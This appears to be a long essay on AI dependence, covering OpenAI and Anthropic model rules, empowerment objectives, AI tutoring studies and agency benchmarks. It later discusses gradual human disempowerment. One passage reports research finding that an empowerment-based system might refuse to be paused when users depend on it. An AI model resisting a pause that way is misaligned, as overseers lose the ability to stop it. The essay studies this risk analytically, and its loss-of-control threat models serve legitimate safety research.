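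### What OpenAI asks of GPT

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sorts instructions into levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation. Context alone can override a guideline, the lowest level, so a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI preferred to put as many instructions as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic.

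OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two additions from 2025 that are relevant to dependence. In September, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives", which concerns aims such as revenue and time on site. In October, it added "Respect real-world ties" at root level to discourage language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. This rule applies even if the user sees the assistant as a companion, and it bars relationships that undermine the user's capacity or desire for meaningful contact with other people.

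On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. One of the five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also lists a new principle about supporting users' own understanding and decisions.

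The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to Anthropic's test. Passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) tell GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email, so GPT can raise that possibility. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Mowshowitz still sees OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character.

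Who can switch a rule off matters a good deal for dependence. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, and these include the new guidance on agency, which consists of defaults. OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection, and the 2025 rule on real-world ties was one of them. In effect, OpenAI let users choose how much of their thinking to hand over, but it did not let them switch off the protection against isolation.

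Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. The code's highest priority is that people can control and stop an AI system, which is different from whether a user could manage without one.

### Code, comfort and every decision

The two companies' rules lead to much the same reply when someone asks for code. The shop owner gets her script. If the student pastes in his assignment sheet, Claude can infer that he is supposed to be learning, and a GPT model following the new guidance on agency might offer to explain the loop. If he says he only wants the script, both would probably give it to him. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and OpenAI lets users change the default amount of explanation.

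The rules also lead to similar behaviour in most conversations with the woman who has moved into a flat alone. Claude should comfort her while showing that it cares about her having other support, and GPT can be kind to her without encouraging her to withdraw from people. The rules differ if she says that she has thought about it, prefers the assistant to her friends, and wants it to stop mentioning them. Her considered preference carries a lot of weight under Anthropic's test, although Claude could still infer that the dependence is bad for her. It carries very little under OpenAI's root-level rule, which is meant partly to prevent people from losing the desire for human company.

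A third user asks the assistant to decide everything. In the morning he asks what to eat and wear, and by the evening he asks whether to take a job in another city. He would probably endorse each small request, since letting an assistant choose his breakfast does him no harm, but he might be appalled by the full list at the end of the month. Askell and Carlsmith write about acceptable "forms of reliance", which suggests that Claude should judge the overall pattern, even though it sees the requests one at a time.

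In its guidance on agency, OpenAI asks GPT to strengthen people's ability to choose, which seems to fit this user better. But this is a default, so he can presumably override it by telling GPT to just decide. That may be right for someone whose depression makes every small choice exhausting, and who has more energy to decide about the job if somebody else picks the shirt. The rule on real-world ties, like any rule that names specific outcomes, covers only the ones its writers thought of. It may not help him either, since he can hand over all these decisions and still see his friends every weekend.

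### Whose reflection counts

The student might give different answers about his scripts at midnight before a deadline, in the exam room, and at age forty in a job that doesn't involve coding. Anthropic's short phrase doesn't specify which answer counts.

The test also doesn't specify how much the person has to know. Whether the grant writer would endorse letting her skill fade depends on how likely she is to lose access. Neither she nor Claude knows that, though the company that suspends accounts has a much better idea.

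The philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want. This handles the case of the student at midnight, because his idealised self isn't tired and knows what the exam will be like. But nobody can consult that self, and the more we idealise him, the less he resembles the student who has to live with the result.

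A less demanding version of the test is more useful. Claude can tell the grant writer the facts most likely to change her mind, such as that skills fade without practice and that companies sometimes suspend accounts, and then see whether she still approves. Askell and Carlsmith already ask Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want. Her approval would still rest on incomplete information, but so do other decisions she makes, such as taking out a mortgage.

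### When dependence shapes the approval

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox has unknowingly adjusted what he wants to what he can get. It differs from deliberately training oneself to want less.

Dependence could have a similar effect. After a year of getting finished scripts from Claude, the student finds programming alone slow and humiliating, and decides that he never really liked it. If Claude asked whether he endorsed his reliance, he would say yes and mean it. But the reliance helped produce the preference behind that answer, so the answer is poor evidence that the reliance was good for him.

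A defender of the test can reply that every preference has causes. A woman may love opera only because her parents took her to it, and nobody discounts her preference for that reason. If we threw out every preference that experience had shaped, a person would have none left on which to base an endorsement.

That is true, so we need a way to tell sour grapes from learning. Elster suggested that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change back, while preferences based on experience of both options are more stable. If the student spent two weeks on easy problems with a patient tutor and started to enjoy programming again, his dislike was probably sour grapes. The experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks was a rough version of this test, but it left unclear whether they wanted AI any less afterwards.

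Another philosopher, John Christman, asks whether a person would have resisted the process that formed their preference if they had paid attention to it. The shop owner would have resisted if she had known that the company was training its assistant to write tangled code. Askell and Carlsmith give Claude a similar check for manipulation. Claude should be suspicious if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or in a way that would upset the person if they found out.

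But nobody hid anything from the student. If he had seen a film of his year when he enrolled, he might have objected to it, though he might not mind it now. The earlier answer deserves more weight because the dependence could not have influenced it. Anthropic's exception for people who have said they want to improve helps him, provided that Claude knows what he said.

OpenAI's rule on real-world ties avoids the problem for emotional dependence. The rule covers the desire for human contact as well as the capacity for it, so a user who has stopped wanting friends doesn't thereby consent to losing them. But it treats people the same way if they have changed their minds for good reasons, such as a man who no longer wants to see a friend who bullied him. A model applying the rule sensibly would look at his contact with people in general.

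### Judging from one conversation

The shop owner and the student can send the same message. Suppose 100 people ask for a stock-keeping script and ten of them would, on reflection, rather learn to write it. If the assistant explained the code for ten minutes before handing it over, the other 90 would lose a total of 15 hours. If it instead added one sentence offering an explanation, which takes three seconds to read, all 100 would lose a total of five minutes.

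So the assistant doesn't have to guess correctly if it can easily ask. This is the best reply to the objection that it knows too little, but asking has limits. A student with a deadline will decline the offer every time, and Askell and Carlsmith consider unnecessary questions during simple tasks a fault.

Memory would help with the student, because an assistant that remembered his last six scripts could notice that he had never written one himself. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new version has a subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. But memories can also be misleading, because the student may have written "just give me the code" on the worst night of term and wouldn't want the assistant to treat that as his considered view for the next two years.

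Worked examples in the document could show a model how to handle these hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show a model or a reader what OpenAI wants when the considerations conflict.

### Whether the test hides paternalism

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against people who claim to know what our "real" self wants. They can then ignore what we say and insist that they are respecting our wishes. An assistant could do this to the student by giving him half a script on the grounds that he would want that if he thought about it. A teacher who refuses to give him the answer is at least open about overruling him.

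OpenAI warns of this danger in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, saying that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism or worse.

Anthropic's best defence is that its test limits what Claude does, not what the user may do. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude not to foster the wrong kind of reliance, but this doesn't give it a general licence to withhold help. They criticise lecturing people who haven't asked for it, doubting their ability to make informed decisions, and giving them a watered-down answer without telling them why. If Claude won't do part of a task, it has to say so. So Claude's prediction of what the student would endorse on reflection should affect what it points out to him, but he should still get the whole script if he insists.

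This mostly answers Berlin's worry. Some steering remains, because a model that talks to millions of people has to select which considerations to raise, and its developer trains it to do so. But a model that never mentioned the exam would also steer the student.

Paternalism is easier to justify with children, whose preferences are still forming. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When a teenager faces a credible risk, the model should encourage them to involve parents and other trusted adults. It should also make clear that AI can't replace real-world care. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, told OpenAI that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance their use with human interaction. A fourteen-year-old who spends every evening with a chatbot may sincerely approve of it, but she has had little chance to find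 out what else she might want.

### People who have no one else

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI trained its default model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. Clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. The retired bus driver's attachment to his assistant is exclusive, but only because his wife and close friends are dead. A model trained to detect exclusive attachment may well detect it in him and tell him to spend more time with other people, which is hard for him because he is deaf and can hardly manage the stairs.

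Suppose his evenings with the assistant are worth 6 units a month, and joining the lunch club would bring him to 8. If the assistant urged him every night to meet people, this might lower the value of their conversations to 5 and give him a 10% chance of joining. He could then expect 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3, less than his current 6. The nightly urging would help him only if it gave him more than a one-in-three chance of joining. If the assistant instead mentioned the club once, without spoiling their conversations, and he had the same 10% chance of joining, he could expect 6.2.

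Askell and Carlsmith give another reason to avoid mechanical advice. They think that training Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might teach it that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The bus driver would probably notice that the advice was meant to protect Claude rather than help him.

One argument for a firm rule is that the woman in her new flat, who has friends across town, may write messages very like the bus driver's. A model can't always distinguish the two, and one that simply comforted everybody would make it easier for her to stop calling those friends. But a model can follow a rule against encouraging isolation without being cold to either of them. It can talk with the bus driver for two hours without suggesting that it understands him better than any human could. The harm comes when training turns "don't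 cultivate attachment" into "discourage anyone who seems attached". Discouragement is probably easier to train, because a grader can look for a sentence about friends and family.

### Whether models follow the rules

Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance and others for mental health. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The company reported that this work led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour.

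That range covers several kinds of sensitive conversation, so it doesn't measure emotional reliance alone. It also doesn't give the number of bad responses that remained. If 30 in every 100 responses fell short before the update, between 6 and 10.5 would still fall short after it, but if only 2 in 100 did, fewer than one would. OpenAI also graded its model against its own standard. A model can meet that standard in every reply while its users become just as dependent as before.

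Later evidence suggests that the rules changed faster than the models did. In March 2026, six months after adding "No other objectives", OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…". A model pursuing time on site would write that kind of phrase, but the phrases don't prove that this model was doing so, since it may have learned that people like them.

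Outside tests are more recent but fit the companies' rules less closely. The EUDAIMONIA results show that recent models from both companies still do some of the things that worry researchers. But Huang and colleagues used their own design code to test the models, so the results don't measure how often the models comply with the Model Spec or the constitution.

Neither company claims that its models fully follow its rules. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Constantin found the same wording a year later, along with news that OpenAI was testing new training methods to teach its five values. Askell and Carlsmith accept that Claude may fall short of Anthropic's constitution and promise that the company will be open about this, for example in its system cards.

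Compliance with Anthropic's test would be hard to measure even with perfect records. A grader can read a transcript and see whether the assistant urged a lonely user to ignore his family, but not whether the user would endorse his reliance on reflection. Researchers could get better evidence by asking students before a course what they wanted from it, and testing them without the assistant at the end. They could then show each student his original goals and his test score, and ask whether he approved of how he had used the assistant. The programming student might disapprove even if he had given every script a thumbs-up.

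## Whether an assistant should teach people or do the task for them

If the programming student looked back on his year of finished scripts and disapproved, he would probably say that the assistant should have taught him. Many researchers would agree. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its advice as "scaffold, do not substitute". Scaffolding means supporting a learner's own attempt and withdrawing that support as the learner improves. The paper develops the rule for schools but proposes applying it to every AI system that people think with, which would include the one that writes code for the houseplant shop.

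### Why prefer learning

People who want assistants to teach usually give three reasons for users to have a skill, each of which calls for a different lesson. Users may need the skill when the assistant is unavailable, they may need it to check the assistant's work, or they may value being able to do the task themselves.

A student who will be without an assistant in his exam should learn to write whole scripts. If a translator only has to catch mistakes, an assistant that made her translate each contract herself would waste most of her time.

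Better technology could remove the first two reasons but not the third, which is also the most disputed. Some people think that learning things and doing them for oneself is part of a good life for everyone, not only for those who already care about it, like the man who wrote to his brother.

### Living by one's own strength

People who write about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, have long discussed the idea that a good life includes doing things for oneself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's first writers, published a series of blog posts on "fun theory" in December 2008 and January 2009, about what would make life worth living once technology had solved most practical problems.

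In "Living By Your Own Strength", Yudkowsky observes that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and wove their own baskets, while modern people use tools they don't understand and couldn't make. He accepts that civilisation needs specialists, but he thinks a richer future could let people regain some of those abilities. A week later, in "Amputation of Destiny", he criticised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels because superintelligent machines run everything and the humans are hangers-on.

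His post *Free to Optimize* explains strength in terms of optimisation, the ability to "squeeze the future into regions high in your preference ordering", or make the future more like what you want. Living by your own strength means doing this for your own future, however imperfectly. He would rather live in a world with better rules that people can understand than in one where a kindly power arranges each person's life.

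By this definition, the shop owner's assistant may well add to her strength, because she decided that her website should stop selling plants she doesn't have and the assistant made that change. Yudkowsky's worry applies to the man who asks an assistant what to eat, what to wear and which job to take. So *Free to Optimize* is a better argument for letting people direct their own lives than for teaching them to code. The post about bows and baskets supports learning skills, but it offers little guidance on which ones, and nobody has time to learn them all.

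In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines machines so capable that human effort has no practical use, even for learning or bringing up children. People could still set themselves goals that count only if they reach them unaided, much as a climber ignores the cable car. If that is right, an assistant should respect such goals when people have them but has no reason to impose them.

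### The case for just doing it

Most people who call a plumber would be annoyed if he made them help with the repair. Their time is their own, and they have decided to spend it on something else. Giving them a lesson they didn't ask for also implies that they were wrong about what they need to know, which is condescending even when the teacher is polite.

Being made to learn a task is hardest on people with the least time and schooling. Suppose a hospital cleaner who has two jobs and left school at fifteen gets a letter demanding that she repay a benefit she never received. An assistant could write her reply in a minute. If it asked everyone to attempt a first draft, a solicitor with the same letter would need ten minutes, but the cleaner would need a whole evening.

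There is some evidence that less skilled workers gain the most from AI assistance. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI system that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 14% more problems an hour on average, but the newest and least skilled improved by about a third. Some of the improvement lasted when the system was down, so the agents had apparently learned from the suggestions, even though they weren't designed to teach.

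For schoolwork, the argument from disadvantage favours teaching instead. If the cleaner has a daughter and can't afford a tutor, the daughter may lose more than a solicitor's child would by having an assistant write her essays, because she has fewer other chances to learn.

It helps to ask what the task is for. The cleaner's letter is meant to change the council's mind, and it will do that equally well whoever writes it. Nobody needs the student's stock-keeping script, which his lecturer set only to teach him and will delete after running it once. An assistant can often tell from the request which kind of task it has been given, so it can write the cleaner's letter and offer to help the student with his first attempt. The question is less useful for the letters to the brother, which are partly for the brother and partly for the man who writes them.

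### Empowerment as an objective

A developer who wanted to train an assistant to leave people more capable would need some way to measure that. One candidate is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005 as the most information a person's actions can carry about what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the person's present situation, A is the action she takes, and S′ is the situation that follows. I is the mutual information between A and S′, or how many bits you would learn about the outcome by finding out what she did. We take the maximum over all the ways she could choose her actions. Engineers call this quantity a channel capacity and use it to measure the most information a telephone line can carry. Here the channel runs from her action to the situation that follows.

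Suppose a woman is in room A, and a door leads to room B.

| The door | What she can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | She stays in A whatever she does | 0 bits |
| Unlocked | A or B, as she chooses | 1 bit |
| Sticks half the time | A for certain, or an even chance of B | 0.32 bits |
| Unlocked, with a second door to B | A or B, as she chooses | 1 bit |
| Locked, but a robot opens it when she asks | A or B, as she chooses | 1 bit |

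She fully controls two outcomes, so she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The second door adds nothing because it leads to the same place. A sticking door reduces her total by about two thirds of a bit because her choice no longer guarantees where she ends up.

In the last row, the woman has 1 bit of empowerment whether she carries a key or depends on the robot, which is a problem for using empowerment to argue for teaching. Similarly, an assistant that writes any script the student asks for gives him great power over what his computer does, and being unable to write one himself doesn't lower his score under the formula.

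### From moon landers to code

To their knowledge, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) were the first to try empowerment as a way of assisting real people. Their paper, *AvE*, imagines someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or move the objects and let them walk. Du and colleagues prefer clearing the path because it leaves the person in charge and doesn't require the robot to know the person's destination.

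The first test used a grid with a simulated person boxed in at the centre. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment always got them to their goal. An assistant that tried to guess the goal from a list succeeded only about half the time when the true goal wasn't on the list, and it sometimes failed because it had put a block on top of the goal. But when the list was short and included the true goal, guessing always worked and took about half as many steps as raising empowerment.

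Twenty people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. They succeeded 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for a rough measure of empowerment, based on how widely the lander's final positions varied. The second copilot mostly kept the craft steady. If that reward was too large, though, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing.

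A craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground, but the player wanted to land. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a later paper on the same approach, identifies this as perhaps the approach's main safety risk, since empowerment can conflict with goals that close off others. Marrying someone, moving to a small island, and spending three years on a programming degree are all goals of this kind.

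In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. They trained a coding assistant on programs written by people, using a second model to judge how predictable each stretch of code was. The assistant learned to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer would have a real decision to make. For example, if the second model gives each successive piece of code a 90% chance and the cut-off for the combined chance is 50%, the assistant would write six pieces and stop, because the chance of all six is 53% and the chance of all seven is 48%.

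In a test with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share of them. This is a good way to leave decisions to people who already know how to program, but it could teach the student badly, since he needs to practise exactly the loops that a language model can easily predict.

### Bystanders, menus and breakdowns

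An assistant that empowers its user can also disempower other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, an assistant and a bystander. An assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 56% of the worlds, depending on what the assistant could do. In one world, the assistant pushed boxes towards the square the bystander was trying to reach, couldn't pull them back, and then stayed on that square for the rest of the run. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective helped in about half of the affected worlds, but the user then reached fewer goals.

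Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to fix several of these problems. Their measure counts the goals a person could reach, allows for human mistakes, and gives extra weight to people with little power. For each person, it squares the probability of reaching each goal, adds the squares, and takes the logarithm, so that goals the person can reliably reach count for more than unlikely ones.

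Allowing for mistakes matters when there are many options. Suppose a person picks the option she wants 10 times out of 11 when there are two, and errs more often as options are added. Under Heitzig and Potham's model, she has 0.73 bits of power with two options, 1.47 with nine and only 0.98 with thirty. An assistant based on their model would therefore show her about nine, while one that maximised empowerment in the original sense would keep adding more.

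Under the new measure, the key isn't automatically better than the robot. If the robot never fails, the woman can reach either room for certain, so she has 1 bit of power with either one. But if the robot has to assume a 10% chance that it will break down, her power when she relies on it falls to log₂(1² + 0.9²) = 0.86 bits, so the robot has a reason to give her a key. Heitzig and Potham suspect that their system would teach people useful skills anyway, but say that reducing dependence would take an extra assumption of this kind, such as a small chance that the system starts acting at random or against people.

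They also find that their system would usually let people pause it, but might refuse if a pause would take too much power away from the people who rely on it. The more its users depended on it, the more reason it would have to refuse.

All of this work is in mathematics and small simulated worlds. Nobody has trained a general-purpose assistant on Heitzig and Potham's objective, and doing so would require a far better model of what people can and can't do than a simulated grid. Their assumption about breakdowns is still useful for ordinary product design, because a company can ask, without computing anything in bits, how its users would manage if the service failed tomorrow.

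### What teaching designs achieve

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known field experiment on a teaching assistant. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in class. Some used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a tutor based on the same model that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. They then took an exam without AI.

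Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils who had only books, but 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice than those with only books and about the same in the exam. So the tutor seems to have prevented the harm, but its users didn't measurably learn more than pupils with only books, even though they did much better in practice.

Besides giving hints, the tutor had the correct solution to each problem and notes on common mistakes, which teachers had provided. The plain chatbot got only about half of the problems right, so some pupils may have done badly because they learned wrong methods from it. Current models would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils would be less likely to learn wrong methods, but they would also have even less reason to check an answer before copying it.

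In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude, and Google added a guided learning mode to Gemini. All three use questions to guide the user through a problem in steps. Anthropic's coding tool also gained a setting that leaves small pieces of a program for the user to write, which might suit the student well. These modes resemble the Turkish tutor, but they don't come with a teacher's notes on each exercise, and the user can switch them off.

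A simpler design makes people commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others, which made people wait for the advice or click to request it. The 199 participants were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted less of the wrong advice under these designs than when the advice simply appeared with an explanation, though they still accepted some. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. The experiment studied overreliance, so it doesn't show whether committing to an answer first helps people learn.

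*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. In it, 270 secondary-school students worked out how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the problem with an AI assistant that asked for evidence, raised objections and wouldn't make the decision for them. Another did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and a third had ordinary lessons. All the students filled in worksheets before and after, which the researchers scored from 7 to 28.

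| Group | Before | After | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation with AI | 12.3 | 18.3 | 5.99 |
| Investigation without AI | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.63 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.59 |

About 2 points of the AI group's lead over ordinary lessons came from the investigation itself, and about 1.4 came from the AI. The AI helped most with planning how to carry out a decision and how to tell whether it was working. Students who checked the AI's claims against their sources more often also gained more, although keen students would probably check more and learn more anyway.

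Gousopoulos assigned whole classes rather than individual students, so one good teacher could account for some of the difference. The AI group was also briefed on how to question and check an AI's answers, which might by itself have helped with the worksheets. None of the 1,890 before-and-after ratings went down, which is surprising on a four-level scale, since some students have bad days and markers don't agree perfectly. It could mean that the markers knew which worksheets came second. The study also had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show that an assistant that asks questions is better than one that answers them.

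### Measuring whether assistants teach

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they think support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future through their actions. They used one model to write 500 user messages for each behaviour and another to mark the replies.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
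|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to be the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim unprompted | 39.6% |
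| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting a user's unusual values | 42.1% |

The result for learning is worse than it looks, because the simulated users had asked for guidance without the answer. The typical model still explained every step and then stated the answer, which can't be defended as respecting the user's time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 62.0%, and the best OpenAI model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. Both date from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

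The marking is strict, however. A reply marked out of 10 loses 7 points for giving the answer, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 4 for leaving out background. A model could do as the user asked and give one good hint, yet score only 2. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. They accept that some people will prefer a lower-scoring assistant. An experienced user, for example, may know that her question is vague and still prefer a best guess to a clarifying question.

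Cognitive Atrophy Bench is about emotional support rather than studying. In *When AI helps too much*, Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026) describe someone who talks to an AI after a difficult day. The AI listens, comforts them and suggests what to do next. Nothing in the conversation is unsafe, but if this happens every evening, the AI may take over work the person used to do for themselves.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) measures this by giving five models what clients had said in real counselling conversations. Reviewers with clinical training scored a sample of the replies. The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean the model did more of the client's thinking, for example by giving firm advice or assuming it knew what the client meant. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages and between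 0.48 and 0.57 in longer conversations. Claude had the lowest score in both. All five asked fewer open questions as conversations went on.

The benchmark measures less than its name suggests. Badawi and colleagues acknowledge that they scored replies and didn't measure any change in users. The clients had been talking to human counsellors, so none of them reacted to a model's advice. The index is also based on the view that a counselling client should find her own answer. That view is reasonable for someone deciding whether to leave her boyfriend, but less so for someone who has asked three times how to get to sleep and wants direct advice.

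### When the plain answer is one click away

Teaching modes can help only people who use them, and much of the evidence suggests that people won't use them if they have an easier option. In the persistence trials, more than twice as many people mainly asked the assistant for answers as asked for hints. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that best kept them from accepting bad advice. This is likely because, as Favero and colleagues note, students often take effort as a sign that they are learning badly, so they prefer the method that feels easier.

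Yet students say they want to be taught. Favero and colleagues read 49 essays about AI and learning by pupils at three Swiss schools, most of them about 17. In 26 of the essays, the pupil described a way AI could support thinking instead of replacing it, such as by asking questions or giving feedback without the solution. Some may have written what they thought a teacher wanted to read, since these were school essays. Even a pupil who sincerely wants a tutor can sometimes just want the answer. One admitted feeling no need to think because AI "would always do the task faster and better".

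The classroom studies avoided this problem by removing the choice. Pupils with the Turkish tutor couldn't switch to the plain chatbot during the sessions, and Gousopoulos's students could use their AI only in supervised lessons. Their results are therefore a better guide to what a school can achieve than to what happens when a student at home can choose whether to use a study mode.

A developer could let people make the choice in advance, when they are more likely to choose what they would endorse on reflection. In September, the student might tell his assistant not to write complete scripts for his course until after the exam, and to wait a day before acting on any request to change that. The shop owner would never turn the setting on, so it would not affect her. The student could still open a rival company's assistant at midnight, which no single developer can prevent. His university can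 give him a reason not to by making enough of his degree depend on work he does without an assistant, and telling him so at the start.

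## Dependence across institutions and human control of AI

The programming student can set his assistant to make him write his own scripts, but he has no control over whether software firms hire beginners. If they stop because AI does beginners' work, he will have few places to become an experienced programmer. This could happen without any firm intending it, since each may only have noticed that it could manage without trainees this year.

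### How ten hospitals lose their fallback

Suppose ten hospitals in one region use the same AI system to read scans. Each also employs enough radiologists to read the urgent scans if the system fails, which it rarely does.

When two radiologists at one hospital retire, the manager spends their salaries on nurses, and over the next few years the other hospitals do much the same. Trainees used to learn by reading routine scans, but now too few senior staff are left to supervise them. The region's training programme closes, and so does the agency that supplied temporary radiologists. All ten hospitals have built their records around one AI system, so a rival company can't win customers and leaves the market. After eight years, a hospital that wanted its old department back would be unable to find radiologists to hire or another AI system to buy.

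An invented example shows why nobody stops this. Ten hospitals can each save 3 units a year by cutting their fallback staff, and each year there is a 10% chance of a long outage at all ten. In an outage, a hospital without fallback staff loses 10 units. Each of the other nine also loses 5 units, because that hospital sends them urgent patients and has no doctors to lend.

A hospital that cuts its staff therefore saves 3 and adds only 0.1 × 10 = 1 to its own expected losses, so it gains 2 whatever the others do. But if all ten cut their staff, each can expect to lose 0.1 × (10 + 9 × 5) = 5.5 a year. Even after saving 3, each is 2.5 worse off than if all ten had kept their staff. No hospital can fix this alone, because rehiring would cost it 3 and save it only 1.

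If the chance of an outage were below about 5.5% a year, the hospitals would be right to let the staff go. Above 30%, each hospital would keep them out of self-interest. Between those figures, it makes sense for each manager to let her own hospital's staff go, but all ten hospitals end up worse off than if they had all kept them. The hospitals could agree to keep their staff, or the health ministry could require it, but this needs to happen before the training programme closes and rehiring becomes much more expensive.

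*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a process in which smaller disruptions weaken a society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. According to the paper, no single system causes this, so much of the protection has to come from managing how society adopts AI.

### Institutions that no longer need people

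Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over whole societies in this piecemeal way. They start from the premise that economies and governments currently serve people fairly well but are not guaranteed to. People hold them to this partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need gives people influence even where they have no vote, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

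If AI does most of this work, people lose that influence, and their votes and purchases may count for less too. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. Because these states depend less on taxing their citizens, they often have less reason to listen to them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might also have less reason to listen to its citizens, even though they would still depend on it.

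The change could begin before AI can replace people. If governments, employers and parents expect that nobody will need radiologists in fifteen years, they may stop paying to train them now, and the resulting shortage would be a reason to use more AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that in the worst case, people could lose all real say over resources and events, and perhaps even the means to stay alive, without any AI system seizing power.

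Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who noticed their loss of influence could stop it, because they would need that influence to act. They also doubt that governments would act as a check on companies that had stopped serving people, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence governments. These arguments show that the safeguards could fail, but not that they would. The hospitals' problem, for example, is quite visible, and a health ministry that still answered to voters could solve it with one regulation.

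The oil comparison is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a country with good institutions may be able to keep them. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and a country that relied on AI in all of these roles would be in a position no oil state has been in.

Being needed doesn't reliably protect people either. Slave-owning societies depended on the people they enslaved and treated them atrociously. Being needed seems to protect people mainly when they are free to withhold their work. States also support people whose work they don't need, such as a retired bus driver. But he has a vote, and the taxpayers who fund his pension expect to grow old themselves. It is hard to say how long that support would last if nobody's work were needed.

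*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection matters a great deal to the claim about whole societies, because a government will still need people if AI stalls when it can do only some of their work. It matters much less to the case of the hospitals, because the system they came to depend on only had to read scans.

### When switching off costs too much

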